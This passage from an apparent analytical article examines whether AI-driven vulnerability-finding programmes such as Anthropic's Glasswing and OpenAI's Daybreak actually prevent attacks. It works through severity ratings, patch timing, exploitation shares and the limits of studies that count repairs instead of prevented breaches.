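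The severity of the flaws is also in doubt. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so Anthropic's discovery of that flaw made the project no safer.

Repair goes faster when a company owns the code. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, and attributes this to companies fixing their own software instead of waiting for volunteers. In the 182-day example, partners that repair their own products may be near the 30- or 90-day rows, while much open-source software looks closer to the 365-day row. The tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, so a good deal of useful repair didn't depend on Mythos.

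### Why flaws found don't measure attacks prevented

A discovery prevents an attack only if the flaw is real, users install the fix in time, and someone would otherwise have exploited that flaw. Suppose a model reports 1,000 candidate flaws, 900 are real, and users install fixes for 450 of those in time. If attackers would otherwise have exploited 2% of the flaws, close to the share for Glasswing firms before the launch, the reports prevent the exploitation of 9 flaws. One of the nine might have led to thousands of break-ins and the rest to hardly any.

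Attackers who lose one route can also take another, so a criminal whose exploit stops working may send a fake invoice instead. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's figures for 2025, in which 20% of breaches began with exploited flaws, 22% with stolen or misused logins and 16% with phishing. The clearest prevented crime in Anthropic's May update did not involve a software patch. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account.

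Mosk looks at attacks, using two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. After the launch, the share of Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within three months fell, but the firms together still disclosed about 6.5 such flaws a month, as they had before. For example, if a firm discloses 400 flaws and attackers exploit 6, the share is 1.5%. If it discloses 800 and attackers still exploit 6, the share halves, although its customers are no safer from the attacks that happened.

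The extra flaws didn't attract extra attacks, which is good news because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. A standard scoring system had rated the new flaws about as likely to be exploited as the earlier ones. Mosk's analysis shows that attackers weren't using the additional flaws, but not that they would have found them later. His abstract goes further, saying that the model helped defenders fix flaws "before attackers exploited them". If Glasswing had beaten attackers to flaws they were about to use, the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the public learns of them) should eventually fall, but it hasn't yet.

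Six months may be too short to see that effect. Before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The 13 firms together also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to tell from chance. The firms' own security teams detect some of the attacks, so a change in how hard they look could alter the count.

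Daybreak would be harder to study in this way. Its users apply at different times, and those who apply may already be planning to look harder for flaws, which would make the programme appear more effective than it is. The CVE catalogue doesn't show who had access, so a researcher would need OpenAI's membership records to separate users from non-users. OpenAI's figures for Patch the Planet have the same limit as Anthropic's counts, because they measure repairs and not attacks.
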